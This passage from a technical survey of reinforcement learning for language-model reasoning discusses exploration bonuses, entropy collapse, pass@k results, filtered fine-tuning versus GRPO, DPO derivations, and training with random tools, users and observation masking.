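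Those counts are useless for text because long prefixes almost never recur. If two responses agree on each successive token with probability 0.8, they share their first 50 tokens about once in 70,000 pairs. Beyond the opening, nearly every count is one, so a new wording gets the same bonus as a new idea. Adding the bonus at every token mainly rewards length.

Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, count final answers instead. Even with many samples, their starting models gave fewer than 50 different answers per mathematics question on average. An answer $a$ to question $x$ that has appeared $N(x,a)$ times earns a bonus of

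$$\min\big(1,\ 1/\sqrt{N(x,a)}\big).$$

The update leaves out the answer tokens, so the model cannot learn to get the bonus by giving a new number after old reasoning.

Determinism removes much of the usual reason for this bonus. In a random environment, repeating an action improves a noisy estimate of its value. When the environment is deterministic, a single try shows whether an answer is right, so there is no reason to repeat a wrong one. With the plain bonus, models solved more of the training questions but did not consistently do better on tests. Song and colleagues suspect this was because the models kept revisiting wrong answers.

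The best version subtracts a constant from the bonus. If the constant is 0.5, answers seen fewer than four times gain reward and those seen more than four times lose it. This version outperformed GRPO in most tests with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The reason is less certain, because subtracting a constant does not change the average gradient. This version also switches off the bonus when every response in a group is correct, which does change the average gradient and may explain some of the improvement.

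A further variant penalises answers that appear repeatedly in the current group. With this penalty, the Qwen model averaged 5.39 different answers per eight responses on unsolved questions, compared with 4.81 for GRPO and 4.86 for the version with the constant. The penalty also applies to repeated correct answers and does not fade during training, so it continues to conflict with the goal of accuracy.

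Song and colleagues prove that a learner with $K$ possible lines of reasoning may have to search through about $K$ possibilities, even if there are only $m$ answers. The size of the search depends on $m$ rather than $K$ only if learning from one line of reasoning carries over to others with the same answer. Neural networks generalise this way to some extent, but a proof that the search depends on $m$ has to assume it.

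### Entropy collapse

The entropy of a policy at a prefix,

$$-\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s),$$

measures how widely it spreads its probability over the next token. Training usually lowers it. If entropy falls close to zero, rollouts from the same prompt become nearly identical, their scores match and learning stops. A random environment would still supply some variety.

The loss of diversity spreads between questions because they all share the same weights, so becoming more certain on one makes the model more certain on others. This affects even questions with no correct responses, which produce no gradient themselves. Song and colleagues found that models in training gave fewer different answers to unsolved questions than the starting model gave in the same number of samples. Over a long run, they also solved fewer training questions in total than the starting model did by plain sampling.

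Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPS* (short for Steering Probability Squeezing), trace part of the collapse to penalties for unlikely tokens. In a softmax policy, each token has a score $z_j$ and a probability proportional to $e^{z_j}$. Penalising token $i$ with step size $\eta$ changes the scores by

$$\Delta z_j=\eta\,\big(\pi_j-\mathbf 1[j=i]\big),$$

where the indicator $\mathbf 1[j=i]$ is 1 for the penalised token and 0 for the others. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and an update penalises the third with $\eta=1$. The new probabilities are 95.6%, 4.3% and 0.2%. The second token did nothing wrong, yet it lost half its probability to the favorite. Real steps are much smaller, but training takes many of them.

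To counter this, Huo and colleagues alternate reinforcement learning with a stage they call inverse reinforcement learning, which trains the model to imitate a selection of its own earlier responses, favoring those to which it assigns low probability. This adds variety, but it also means training on some wrong responses. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, pass@128 on the BRUMO competition reached 63.33%, ten percentage points above GRPO, or three more of the competition's 30 problems.

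### Does training go beyond what the starting model can sample?

A model can become more accurate on one attempt and less likely to succeed in many. Suppose the starting model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these to 95% and 0.1%:

| Model | Average success, one attempt | Average success within 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26% | 96% |
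| After training | 48% | 56% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that trained models led at small $k$ but fell behind their starting models at large $k$ across mathematics, code and visual reasoning. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model led its trained version by about nine points at $k=128$. The researchers concluded that this kind of training makes existing solutions more likely without adding new ones, whereas imitating a stronger teacher can add them.

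Some correct answers could be lucky guesses, since a wrong argument can end in the right number. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for the hardest school mathematics problems that each model had solved. The starting model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing therefore explains little of the result, at least on those problems.

A deeper difficulty is deciding which answers count as new. A softmax gives every token some probability, so the starting model can already produce every possible response, and even choosing tokens at random would eventually produce any given one. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and restrict their claim to realistic numbers of attempts. Their claim therefore depends on how often the starting model succeeds, and a cutoff at 128 or 256 attempts is partly arbitrary.

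*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that the total hides real gains. During ordinary training, the model began to solve some problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts, while it stopped solving others. Some of this change must be chance, because a model with a 0.1% success rate on a problem will fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time, and may then succeed in the next 256. A more convincing experiment in the paper applied updates only to problems with no successes in eight attempts, which raised pass@256 above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks. ROVER's pass@256 on its larger model also exceeded the starting model's, so training on final answers does not always reduce coverage. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that most of the loss occurs on borderline problems, where the model can settle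 on a wrong approach before it samples a rare correct one.

Most of the gain in released models still seems to come from using existing abilities more reliably. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), training corrected a small Qwen model's answers to 29 school mathematics problems, all of which the model could solve within 64 samples before training. However, the paper also finds that longer training can modestly improve reasoning.

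In *What Outcome RL Buys*, the broadest recent test, Yang (2026) compared 20 released models with the reasoning models they started from. At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change in accuracy came from changes in how often the models finished within the limit. With enough tokens, the trained models improved mainly by being right more often on problems the starting models could already solve. Yang counted a problem as newly solved if the starting model finished eight attempts and failed them all, then subtracted the reverse cases to correct for chance. Newly solved problems added at most 2.1 points on any of four test sets. Of 144 physics problems solved by the trained model alone, only 3.5% held up when Yang sampled again or read the solutions.

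Eight attempts is a lenient standard for calling a solution new, so the small number of new solutions is more significant. However, all 20 models were trained from models that had already learned long reasoning, often from stronger teachers, so there may have been less left to discover. Yang also cites earlier work reporting that much longer training expands the set of problems a model can solve.

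Two papers from November 2026 explain why both sides have evidence. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) argues that the answer depends on how often the starting model reaches complete solutions and whether it has the component skills. In its synthetic tasks, reinforcement learning improved only models that already had some successful attempts. A model could have all the component skills and still fail to combine them. Training on examples of how to combine the skills led to a few successes, after which reinforcement learning brought large gains.

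*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) measures this by the number of groups expected to contain a success that uses the new behaviour, which a developer can estimate before a run. In the paper's small artificial world, the new behaviour spread to other tasks only when this number was above a threshold; otherwise, training just strengthened existing behaviour. Successes on different tasks count towards the same total if they use the same skill. With 10,000 problems, groups of 16 and a success rate of 0.001, about 160 groups per pass contain a success. At a rate of one in a million, most passes contain none. The threshold will not transfer directly to a real model, since the paper's formula failed for model sizes and lower learning rates outside the range it was fitted on.

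## When filtering or preference training can replace reinforcement learning

Once a model produces some correct answers, the simplest way to use them is to train the model to imitate them. Filtered fine-tuning samples responses, keeps those the verifier accepts, and trains the model on them with the ordinary next-token loss. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of finished responses and needs no sampling during training. Both methods are much simpler than PPO, and both are better justified in plain text generation than in most of reinforcement learning, because chance does not affect the score a given response receives.

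### Why imitating successes works so well

Suppose scores are 0 or 1. By Bayes' rule, the policy's next-token probabilities among its successful responses are

$$\pi(a_t\mid s_t,R=1)=\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{V(s_t)}.$$

The filtered distribution gives a probability for the next token given the prefix, so it is itself a policy. A model that followed it exactly would write only correct responses. In the two-token example, 38% of responses succeed (30% are AA and 8% are BB). The filtered policy starts with A 79% of the time and then always repeats its first token, so one round of perfect imitation raises the success rate from 38% to 100%.

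Now add chance. A model chooses between option L, which wins half the time whatever the model does, and option S, which leads to a question that the model answers correctly 40% of the time. It picks each option equally often. L then accounts for 25 of every 45 successes, so a perfect imitator picks L with probability 5/9. After S it always answers correctly, because every success with S contained a correct answer. Its success rate is

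$$\tfrac59\times 0.5+\tfrac49\times 1\approx 0.72.$$

Always choosing S and answering correctly would succeed every time. The imitator can copy the choice of L but not the luck that made it succeed. Each further round of the procedure halves the odds of L against S, raising the success rate to 81%, then 88%, then 93%. If L had led to a question that the model answers correctly half the time, one round would have been enough.

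### Asking for a high score

Researchers in robotics and games encountered this problem with return-conditioned learning. A network learns to predict the action from the state and the return the episode eventually earned, and at test time the user asks for a high return. When every score is either 0 or 1, asking for 1 gives the filtered policy above.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) uses a gambling example to show how imitating successful episodes can fail when outcomes depend on chance. One action always gives a reward of 1. Another gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5. If the training data contain each available action equally often, a third of the episodes that earned 1 were lucky gambles. An agent asked for a return of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17, however much data it has. The paper proves that imitation reliably reaches a goal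 only if the environment's responses have the same probabilities in the episodes that reached the goal as in all episodes. Deterministic transitions always meet this condition.

Their remedy is to group episodes by features that are independent of the randomness in the environment's responses, and to label each episode with its group's average return. This raised the best score from 0.80 to 0.99 out of 1 in Connect Four against a randomised opponent, and from 0.57 to 0.81 in the puzzle game 2048.

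A nearly deterministic environment may not be good enough. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, bound the gap between the return requested and the average return achieved by

$$\epsilon\left(\frac1\alpha+2\right)H^2,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest chance that a step departs from a fixed rule, $\alpha$ the share of episodes with the requested return and $H$ the number of steps. The $1/\alpha$ is a real danger. Suppose a good action succeeds 99% of the time, a bad one succeeds 1% of the time, and the old policy chose the good one only 1% of the time. The two actions then contribute equally many successes, and the imitator picks the bad one half the time.

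With $\epsilon=0$ the gap disappears, but the number of samples needed can still grow exponentially with $H$. In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' deterministic example, a value-based method avoids this by combining information from different episodes that pass through the same state. There is little opportunity to do this in text generation, because different prefixes never lead to the same state.

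A larger practical problem is learning the filtered policy. It depends on $V(s_{t+1})$, so imitating it perfectly on a new problem requires predicting which tokens keep a correct answer likely, which can be as hard as solving the problem. Determinism guarantees that an always-correct policy exists whenever the old one sometimes succeeds, but not that a network trained on a few thousand successes will learn it.

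### "RL in Name Only?"

*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) argues that two structural assumptions in the usual formulation make reinforcement learning largely redundant for language models. The first is that the state is just the sequence of tokens so far. The second is that the reward arrives at the end and every token gets an equal share of the credit. Under these assumptions, the paper argues, GRPO amounts to filtered fine-tuning that also learns from failures.

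Their derivation drops GRPO's penalty for leaving the reference policy, sets clipping aside and pads all responses to a common length $H$. Since every token in a response has the same advantage, the advantage moves outside the sum over tokens. With scores of 0 and 1, all correct responses to a prompt share one advantage $\hat A^+$ and all wrong ones share another, $\hat A^-$. That leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1{GH}\Big(\hat A^+\sum_{i\ \text{correct}}\sum_t w_{i,t}+\hat A^-\sum_{i\ \text{wrong}}\sum_t w_{i,t}\Big)\right],$$

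where $G$ is the group size and $w_{i,t}$ the importance ratio of a token. On fresh samples, the gradient makes correct responses more likely and wrong ones less likely, with weights that depend on the prompt.

This derivation does not use deterministic transitions, so it would still hold for the tokens the model chose if a search tool inserted random results between them. Uniform credit matters because it gives every token the same weight. With a critic, the update would still be a weighted version of fine-tuning, but each token would have its own weight.

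Fine-tuning on filtered outputs is still reinforcement learning. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) proves that fine-tuning on valid outputs has the same gradient direction as REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for valid outputs and 0 for the rest. Renaming an update does not change what it can teach, so this equivalence is no reason to doubt whether reinforcement learning teaches new reasoning abilities, although Samineni and colleagues suggest that it is.

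Determinism affects how far one can train on a batch of successes. A small step on fresh successes follows the policy gradient in any environment, but training until the model fully reproduces the batch also copies choices that succeeded only by luck, which is why the imitator above got stuck at 72%.

The methods differ in how they weight prompts. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that each one maximises an increasing function of the success probability $p$. REINFORCE maximises $p$ itself. If the trainer averages over the correct responses to each prompt, the function is close to $\log p$, so raising $p$ from 1% to 2% counts about 35 times as much as raising it from 50% to 51%. This approximation requires many samples per prompt. With eight, the factor is only about four, because most groups of eight for the harder prompt contain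 no correct response and the trainer skips them. If some policy can solve every prompt every time, all these objectives have the same optimum. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of them to plain $p$.

### The experiments and the claim about length

Samineni and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K and on Countdown, a game where the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. Every method sampled five fresh responses per prompt. The filtered versions learned from successful responses only, from failed responses only, or from both with equal fixed weights.

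On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 0.6% to about 65% for the smaller model and from 22.7% to about 85% for the larger one. The methods differed little, and even training on failures alone did about as well as the others, so GSM8K is a poor test of which method is better. The smaller model's starting score of 0.6% probably reflects formatting more than ability. If so, much of its gain came from learning to present an answer.

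On Countdown, a more informative test, training on failures alone did much worse. GRPO and training on both successes and failures reached similar accuracy, about 45% on the smaller model and 70% on the larger. Training on successes alone was slightly ahead of GRPO on the smaller model and behind on the larger, but with two random seeds neither difference is reliable. The experiments support the claim that GRPO's particular weights matter little on these tasks, but they don't show that filtering can replace GRPO in general.

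Samineni and colleagues also argue that responses grow longer during training because GRPO spreads credit evenly and divides by length, not because the model learns to reason. As explained earlier, dividing by length does weaken the penalty on long wrong answers, but spreading credit evenly does not by itself. Their derivation also pads every response to length $H$, which removes the effect they describe. On Countdown, wrong responses grew longer while correct ones stayed about the same length, as they predicted. But wrong responses also became rarer, so the remaining ones may have been longer because they came from harder problems.

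A later experiment suggests that division by length is not the only reason responses grow longer. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) used a version of GRPO that does not divide each response's loss by its length, and the responses still became longer.

### What failures, fresh samples and clipping add

Studies comparing filtering with GRPO reach conflicting results, mostly because they use "filtering" to mean quite different procedures. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) drew on about 860,000 mathematics problems to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, sampling new responses in every round. In *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?*, Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026) trained the two small, instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models discussed below on 1,800 school problems. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B on 100 counting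 problems and drew all the filtered samples once, from the starting model.

| Model | Before training | Filtered fine-tuning | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 23.6% | 52.3% | 56.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.1% | 25.9% | 28.4% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 19.8% | 8.7% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.8% | 36.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 67.3% | 69.6% | 78.8% |

Fresh samples probably explain part of the large gap between GRPO and the filtered method on Qwen3-4B. GRPO sampled from the current policy 300 times, while the filtered run never did. Both used 19,200 samples, and Chaudhry tuned only the filtered method, so the gap is not due to fewer samples or a lack of tuning. On a subset of 73 prompts, three rounds of resampling recovered 3.2 points of a 10.9-point gap. Samineni and colleagues resampled throughout, so this does not contradict their results.

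Another likely cause is that Chaudhry kept every correct sample, so easy prompts dominated. Only 595 of the 7,961 samples came from hard prompts, and most of GRPO's gain was on hard problems. Limiting the number of samples per prompt might narrow the gap, though Chaudhry did not test this.

The collapse of Qwen2.5-0.5B is weaker evidence than it looks that a model needs to learn from failures. Carrino and colleagues conclude that it does, and a version of GRPO that ignored below-average responses also scored below the starting model, at 17.0%. But their filter keeps the highest-scoring response to each prompt, and the score includes 0.1 for correct formatting, so when every answer is wrong, the model can learn to imitate a neatly formatted wrong one. The 1.5-billion-parameter model, which presumably failed less often, lost little when trained without failures.

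In theory, failures do not change the average direction of an on-policy update for a given prompt, because they act only as a baseline. But leaving them out makes updates noisier. When all eight responses to a prompt are correct, for example, GRPO makes no update, while filtered fine-tuning imitates all eight. The effects of imitating them cancel on average, but some responses are overrepresented by chance, so the next batch contains more of them and variety shrinks. This fits the results of Xiong and colleagues, in which filtered fine-tuning learned faster for the first 100 to 200 rounds but quickly lost entropy, and GRPO then overtook it.

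Training on failed responses can also hurt. Xiong and colleagues found that prompts where every response was wrong harmed plain REINFORCE, which used rewards of +1 and −1 and no baseline. GRPO skips such prompts, and the researchers attribute most of its lead over REINFORCE to that.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, saw a similar early lead and plateau in an artificial language where a program could check every step. Models trained with filtering produced many invalid shortcuts, while those trained with GRPO increasingly used valid ones that combined several steps. Their explanation is that GRPO discourages a step that is more common in failures than in successes, whereas filtering copies every step of a successful response, valid or not.

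That explanation is incomplete. Suppose an invalid step appears in two of four successes and three of four failures. GRPO makes the step less likely, but so does imitating the successes, which lowers its frequency from five in eight to one in two. The difference in their experiment must also come from something else, such as noise or how each method weights prompts.

Clipping matters when a batch is used for several updates. Adding importance ratios without clipping made Xiong and colleagues' filtered method worse, but adding both raised its score on Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 52.3% to 56.1%, almost matching GRPO. Carrino and colleagues removed both from GRPO and scored about one point higher on each Qwen model. These results are compatible because without ratios there are no extreme weights to clip.

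If a model already succeeds fairly often at a plain-text task with a reliable verifier, filtered fine-tuning is a sensible first attempt. It should resample frequently and limit how much easy prompts contribute. Once entropy drops or performance on hard problems stops improving, RLOO or GRPO is the better choice.

### The best policy near a reference policy

With a penalty of strength $\beta$ for departing from the reference policy, the objective of preference training is

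$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[R(x,y)-\beta\,h_\pi(x,y)\big],$$

where $h_\pi(x,y)=\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ compares the response's log-probability under the two policies.

The best policy has a closed form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for $R$ and substitute it into the objective, which becomes

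$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The KL divergence measures how far two distributions differ. It is never negative and is zero only when they match, so $\pi=\pi^*$ is optimal.

With scores of 0 and 1, the closed form multiplies the reference policy's odds of success by $e^{1/\beta}$. If the reference is the policy in the two-token example, the optimum succeeds 82% of the time at $\beta=0.5$ and 99.99% at $\beta=0.1$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimum approaches the reference policy's distribution over successful responses, which is the target of filtering. A language model can represent both this limit and the optimum at positive $\beta$, because any distribution over responses is a product of next-token probabilities.

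Computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible response. DPO avoids this. Solving the closed form for the score gives

$$R(x,y)=\beta\,h_{\pi^*}(x,y)+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The preference model described earlier depends only on the difference between two scores, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels. The training loss for a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$ is then

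$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

A developer can minimise the direct preference optimisation (DPO) loss on a fixed set of comparisons, without a separate preference model or rollouts. DPO suits human judgments better than checkable answers. When Xiong and colleagues built new pairs from the current model's correct and wrong answers, DPO averaged 48.8% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, below even plain filtering.

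### DPO token by token

This derivation treats the whole response as one action. In *From r to Q\**, Rafailov and colleagues derive the same loss in the token-level MDP. Let $V^*(s)$ be the best achievable average of future reward minus future penalties from prefix $s$. With deterministic transitions, the optimal policy satisfies

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=r_t+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t).$$

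When we sum over a response, the intermediate values cancel, leaving $R(x,y)-V^*(s_0)$. Two responses to the same prompt have the same $V^*(s_0)$, so it cancels when we compare them, just as $Z(x)$ did.

The left-hand side can serve as a credit for each token. In the two-token example at $\beta=0.5$, $V^*$ is 0.62 at the start and 0.41 after a first B, so the response BB gets −0.20 for its first token and +0.59 for its second. Rafailov and colleagues prove that such credits can represent any token-level reward, up to potential-based shaping. They also use the fact that no prefix can recur to prove that every reward function corresponds to exactly one set of optimal action values.

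It is less certain whether DPO learns useful credits from real comparisons. In a summary of a post about a job offer, Rafailov and colleagues changed the salary to 250k and the job to a management position, and the trained model gave low credit to the altered words. This is encouraging, but they show only a few examples. The loss constrains only the total for each response, so with limited data the split between tokens depends on how the network generalises.

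The token view explains why the probability of the preferred responses often falls during DPO training. Averaged over responses from the reference policy, the log-ratio in the loss equals minus a KL divergence, so it must fall as soon as the model changes. Developers often create the reference policy by fine-tuning on the preferred responses, so the probability of those responses drops on average.

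### What fails to cancel when the environment is random

If a tool or user replies at random, the optimal policy can take into account only the average of $V^*(s_{t+1})$ over possible replies. The sum over a transcript $\tau$ then becomes

$$\sum_t\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=R(\tau)-V^*(s_0)-\sum_t\underbrace{\Big(V^*(s_{t+1})-\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s_{t+1})\mid s_t,a_t\big]\Big)}_{\text{luck term}}.$$

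The starting value still cancels between two transcripts, but the luck terms don't, because each transcript has its own. For option L, the correct log-ratio is $0.5-V^*(s_0)$ whether L wins or loses. Without the luck term, it would have to be $1-V^*(s_0)$ after a win and $-V^*(s_0)$ after a loss, and no single probability for L can give both values.

This can cause DPO to favor the choice with the lower average score. Suppose a gamble scores 5 points higher than a safe choice 60% of the time and 50 points lower the rest of the time. The gamble wins about 60% of the comparisons, so DPO makes it more likely, even though it scores 17 points lower on average. A preference model that takes the full transcript as input could in principle learn the scores of both outcomes, and reinforcement learning would then average over them.

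Rafailov and colleagues suggest applying DPO to conversations and to agents that browse the web, but their derivation covers those cases only if the user's or website's replies are deterministic. In 2024, Wei Xiong and others proposed multi-turn DPO for mathematics models that call a code interpreter. Their method leaves the interpreter's output tokens out of the loss. An isolated interpreter returns the same output for the same code, so the luck terms are zero and the formula remains exact.

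With a live search engine or a human user, leaving out the observation tokens is still correct but not enough. A developer can estimate the luck terms with a critic and subtract them, but this means training the critic network that DPO was meant to avoid. Alternatively, the developer can compare two messages written at the same point in a transcript, scoring each by its average result over several continuations. This averages out the luck, much as Paster and colleagues' group averages do, but the developer must be able to restart the environment from that point.

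## What tools, users and other environments change

A language-model agent calls tools, browses websites or talks to users as it works, so other programs and people write part of its transcript. The trainer can no longer work out the next prefix from the model's message alone.

An isolated code sandbox changes the least. The same program on the same files gives the same output, though nobody knows that output before running it. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, write the new state $s'$ and the reply $o$ of such a tool as

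$$s'=\mathcal T(s,a;\xi),\qquad o=\mathcal O(s,a;\xi),$$

where $\xi$ stands for runtime inputs such as the clock. For a given $\xi$ the tool is deterministic, but it can look random to a trainer who leaves $\xi$ out of the state. Live search adds drift. The same query may return different pages next month, so a value estimated early in a run can go out of date even if the policy stays the same.

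Conversations with users add chance and hidden information. In *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, database calls run deterministic Python functions, but a second language model plays the customer and samples each reply. The agent never sees the instructions given to that model. *τ²-Bench* (2025) also gives the user tools. In its telecom tasks, the agent has to ask the user to check or change settings on a simulated phone.

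These are partially observable MDPs, in which the policy sees observations instead of the full state and must act on the history. For a language model, that history is the transcript, and treating the transcript as the state gives an ordinary MDP again. Hidden facts then make the transitions look random. For example, a simulated customer may follow a fixed script that asks for a refund, but given only the transcript so far, the next reply could ask for a refund or an exchange, each with some probability.

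### The luck term

Suppose a tool replies after a first A in the two-token example. With probability 0.8 the reply is good, and the policy then succeeds 60% of the time. With probability 0.2 the reply is bad, and the policy then succeeds 10% of the time. The value of A is still $0.8\times0.6+0.2\times0.1=0.5$, and its advantage is still 0.12, but the change in value from before A to after the reply now depends on which reply the tool gives.

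| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Value after the reply | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Change from the starting value of 0.38 | +0.22 | −0.28 |
| Advantage of A | +0.12 | +0.12 |
| Luck term | +0.10 | −0.40 |

The value falls one time in five after the better choice. The luck term contributes $0.6\,(0.8\times0.10^2+0.2\times0.40^2)=0.024$ to the variance of the score, slightly more than the 0.0216 from the choice of first token. The success rate hasn't changed, so the total variance is still 0.2356, and the second token's contribution falls from 0.2140 to 0.1900.

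Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, give the general version. With no discounting and a reward only at the end, it is

$$R=V(s_0)+\sum_t A(s_t,a_t)+\sum_t B(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}),$$

$$B(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})=V(s_{t+1})-\mathbb E\big[V(s_{t+1})\mid s_t,a_t\big].$$

They treat the environment as a second player called nature, which picks the next state with fixed probabilities. Nature's advantage, $B$, averages to zero after any action, so for a given prompt the variance of the score is the sum of the $\mathbb E[A^2]$ and $\mathbb E[B^2]$ terms.

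In a deterministic environment, $B$ is zero and the equation holds for every episode, whichever policy produced it. A trainer can therefore fit the current policy's values and advantages to old responses without importance ratios. The only constraint is that the advantages average to zero under the current policy, whose probabilities the trainer knows. With random transitions, the fit must also include $B$, which must average to zero over the environment's possible replies. The probabilities of a search engine's or a user's replies are unknown, so Pan and Schölkopf train another network to approximate them. This is the hardest part of the method, and plain text generation doesn't need it.

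An agent's transcript has a point, after the tool call and before the reply, where the model has acted but the environment has not yet responded. A critic that has learned to predict the score at that point estimates the action value directly, which makes it simple to separate the effect of the model's choice from luck. In the example, the value rises from 0.38 to 0.5 when the model writes A, and from 0.5 to 0.6 when the good result arrives. A trainer that skips the reply and compares values only at neighbouring model tokens would credit A with the full increase of 0.22.

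Treating a change in the critic's prediction after a reply as luck can be a mistake when the tool is deterministic. Suppose the model writes a buggy program, and the critic predicts a 50% chance of success before the tests run and 10% after they fail. The code had already determined the test result, so the true value was low before the tests ran. Treating the drop as luck would fail to penalize the model for the bug. The critic's prediction after the reply is therefore a better guide to the value of the model's action when the reply comes from a deterministic sandbox, while the prediction before the reply is better when the tool or user is random.

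### What still works

The policy gradient stays unbiased when transitions are random, as its derivation showed. It also stays unbiased under partial observability, because the policy's probabilities depend only on the transcript.

Group baselines also remain valid, and at a given success rate a score of 0 or 1 is no noisier than in plain text. The difference from plain text appears when the policy has little left to learn. Suppose an agent makes the right calls in all eight rollouts, but the tool fails in two of them. GRPO gives the six successes an advantage of +0.58 and the two failures −1.73. Without the tool, identical responses would get identical scores and cause no update. In this example, the updates to the shared tokens before the failure cancel exactly, ignoring clipping and differences in length, but the updates to later tokens cancel only on average.

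*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 models to answer questions with a search engine. GRPO's average accuracy was about one point higher than PPO's on three of the four models and eight points lower on the fourth. Rewards in the GRPO runs eventually collapsed, while PPO stayed stable. Random search results are unlikely to have caused the collapse, because the search tool used a fixed 2018 copy of Wikipedia and should return the same passages for the same query.

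A trainer who controls the environment's randomness can give every rollout in a group the same schedule of faults. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) measures the possible benefit by the luck share, the fraction of the score's variance that the schedule explains:

$$\lambda=\frac{\operatorname{Var}_\omega\big(\mathbb E[R\mid\omega]\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(R)},$$

where $\omega$ is the schedule. This $\lambda$ is unrelated to the setting in PPO. In the example, the average score is 0.44 when the schedule holds a good result and 0.14 when it holds a bad one, which gives a luck share of 6%. The luck term contributes 10% of the variance, but the schedule has no effect on rollouts that start with B, and the luck share leaves out this interaction.

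Sharing a schedule multiplies the variance of score differences between rollouts by $1-\lambda$. To get the same precision with independent schedules, a trainer would need $1/(1-\lambda)$ times as many comparisons, which is 7% more in the example and twice as many at a luck share of one half. But *Luck Is Not Skill* warns that this factor does not apply to the policy gradient. Sharing also gives a worse estimate of the prompt's average score. At a luck share of one half, eight rollouts with one schedule estimate that average only about as precisely as 1.8 independent ones.

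### Leaving observation tokens out of the loss

The policy gradient sums over the tokens the model chose. Training software can just as easily compute the model's probability for a retrieved document, and including the document would add

$$\sum_j \hat A\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(o_j\mid\text{text before } o_j),$$

where $o_j$ are the observation tokens. For tokens sampled from the policy, $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ averages to zero, which is why subtracting a baseline is harmless. Observation tokens come from somewhere else, so the average is generally not zero. The extra term trains the model to predict documents from successful rollouts and to make documents from failed ones less likely, which is no help in writing better queries.

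The error occurs even with a deterministic search tool. Given the query, the retrieved passage has probability 1 whatever the model's weights are, so it should contribute nothing to the gradient. The language model assigns the passage a much lower probability, which depends on the weights.

Jin and colleagues therefore mask retrieved tokens, keeping them in the model's context but excluding them from the loss. They also exclude these tokens from the penalty for departing from the reference policy and from the token count that divides the loss. An importance ratio computed over the whole response must exclude them too. The same masking is needed for any other text that the software inserts, such as the instruction to rethink that *Search-R1* adds after an invalid action.

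The table gives average scores on seven question-answering datasets. The Llama result comes from *ZeroSearch* (2025), where a language model plays the search engine.

| Model | With masking | Without masking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.1% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.3% | 26.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.1% | 34.5% |

In *SSRL* (2025), masking the search results improved performance even though the model wrote them itself from memory. Those tokens are actions, so masking them removes terms that belong in the gradient. Some of the gain in *Search-R1* may therefore have another cause, such as keeping long passages from dominating the update. The derivation still justifies masking real observations, even where the measured gain is small.

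### When a language model plays the tool

Real services change, fail and cost money, so developers often train agents against simulated ones. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys these simulators, called text world models. Some use a language model to predict the next web page, terminal output or user reply. In others, a language model writes a program that serves as the environment. Such a program is easier to reproduce than a model's predictions and can enforce rules that those predictions might break.

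Random replies from a simulated tool add noise to advantage estimates without adding bias. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this randomness hinders training because the same call in the same state can lead to different final scores, making the estimated advantage inconsistent, so that its sign can change from one rollout to the next. This also happens in plain text, where AA and AB start with the same token and get opposite scores.

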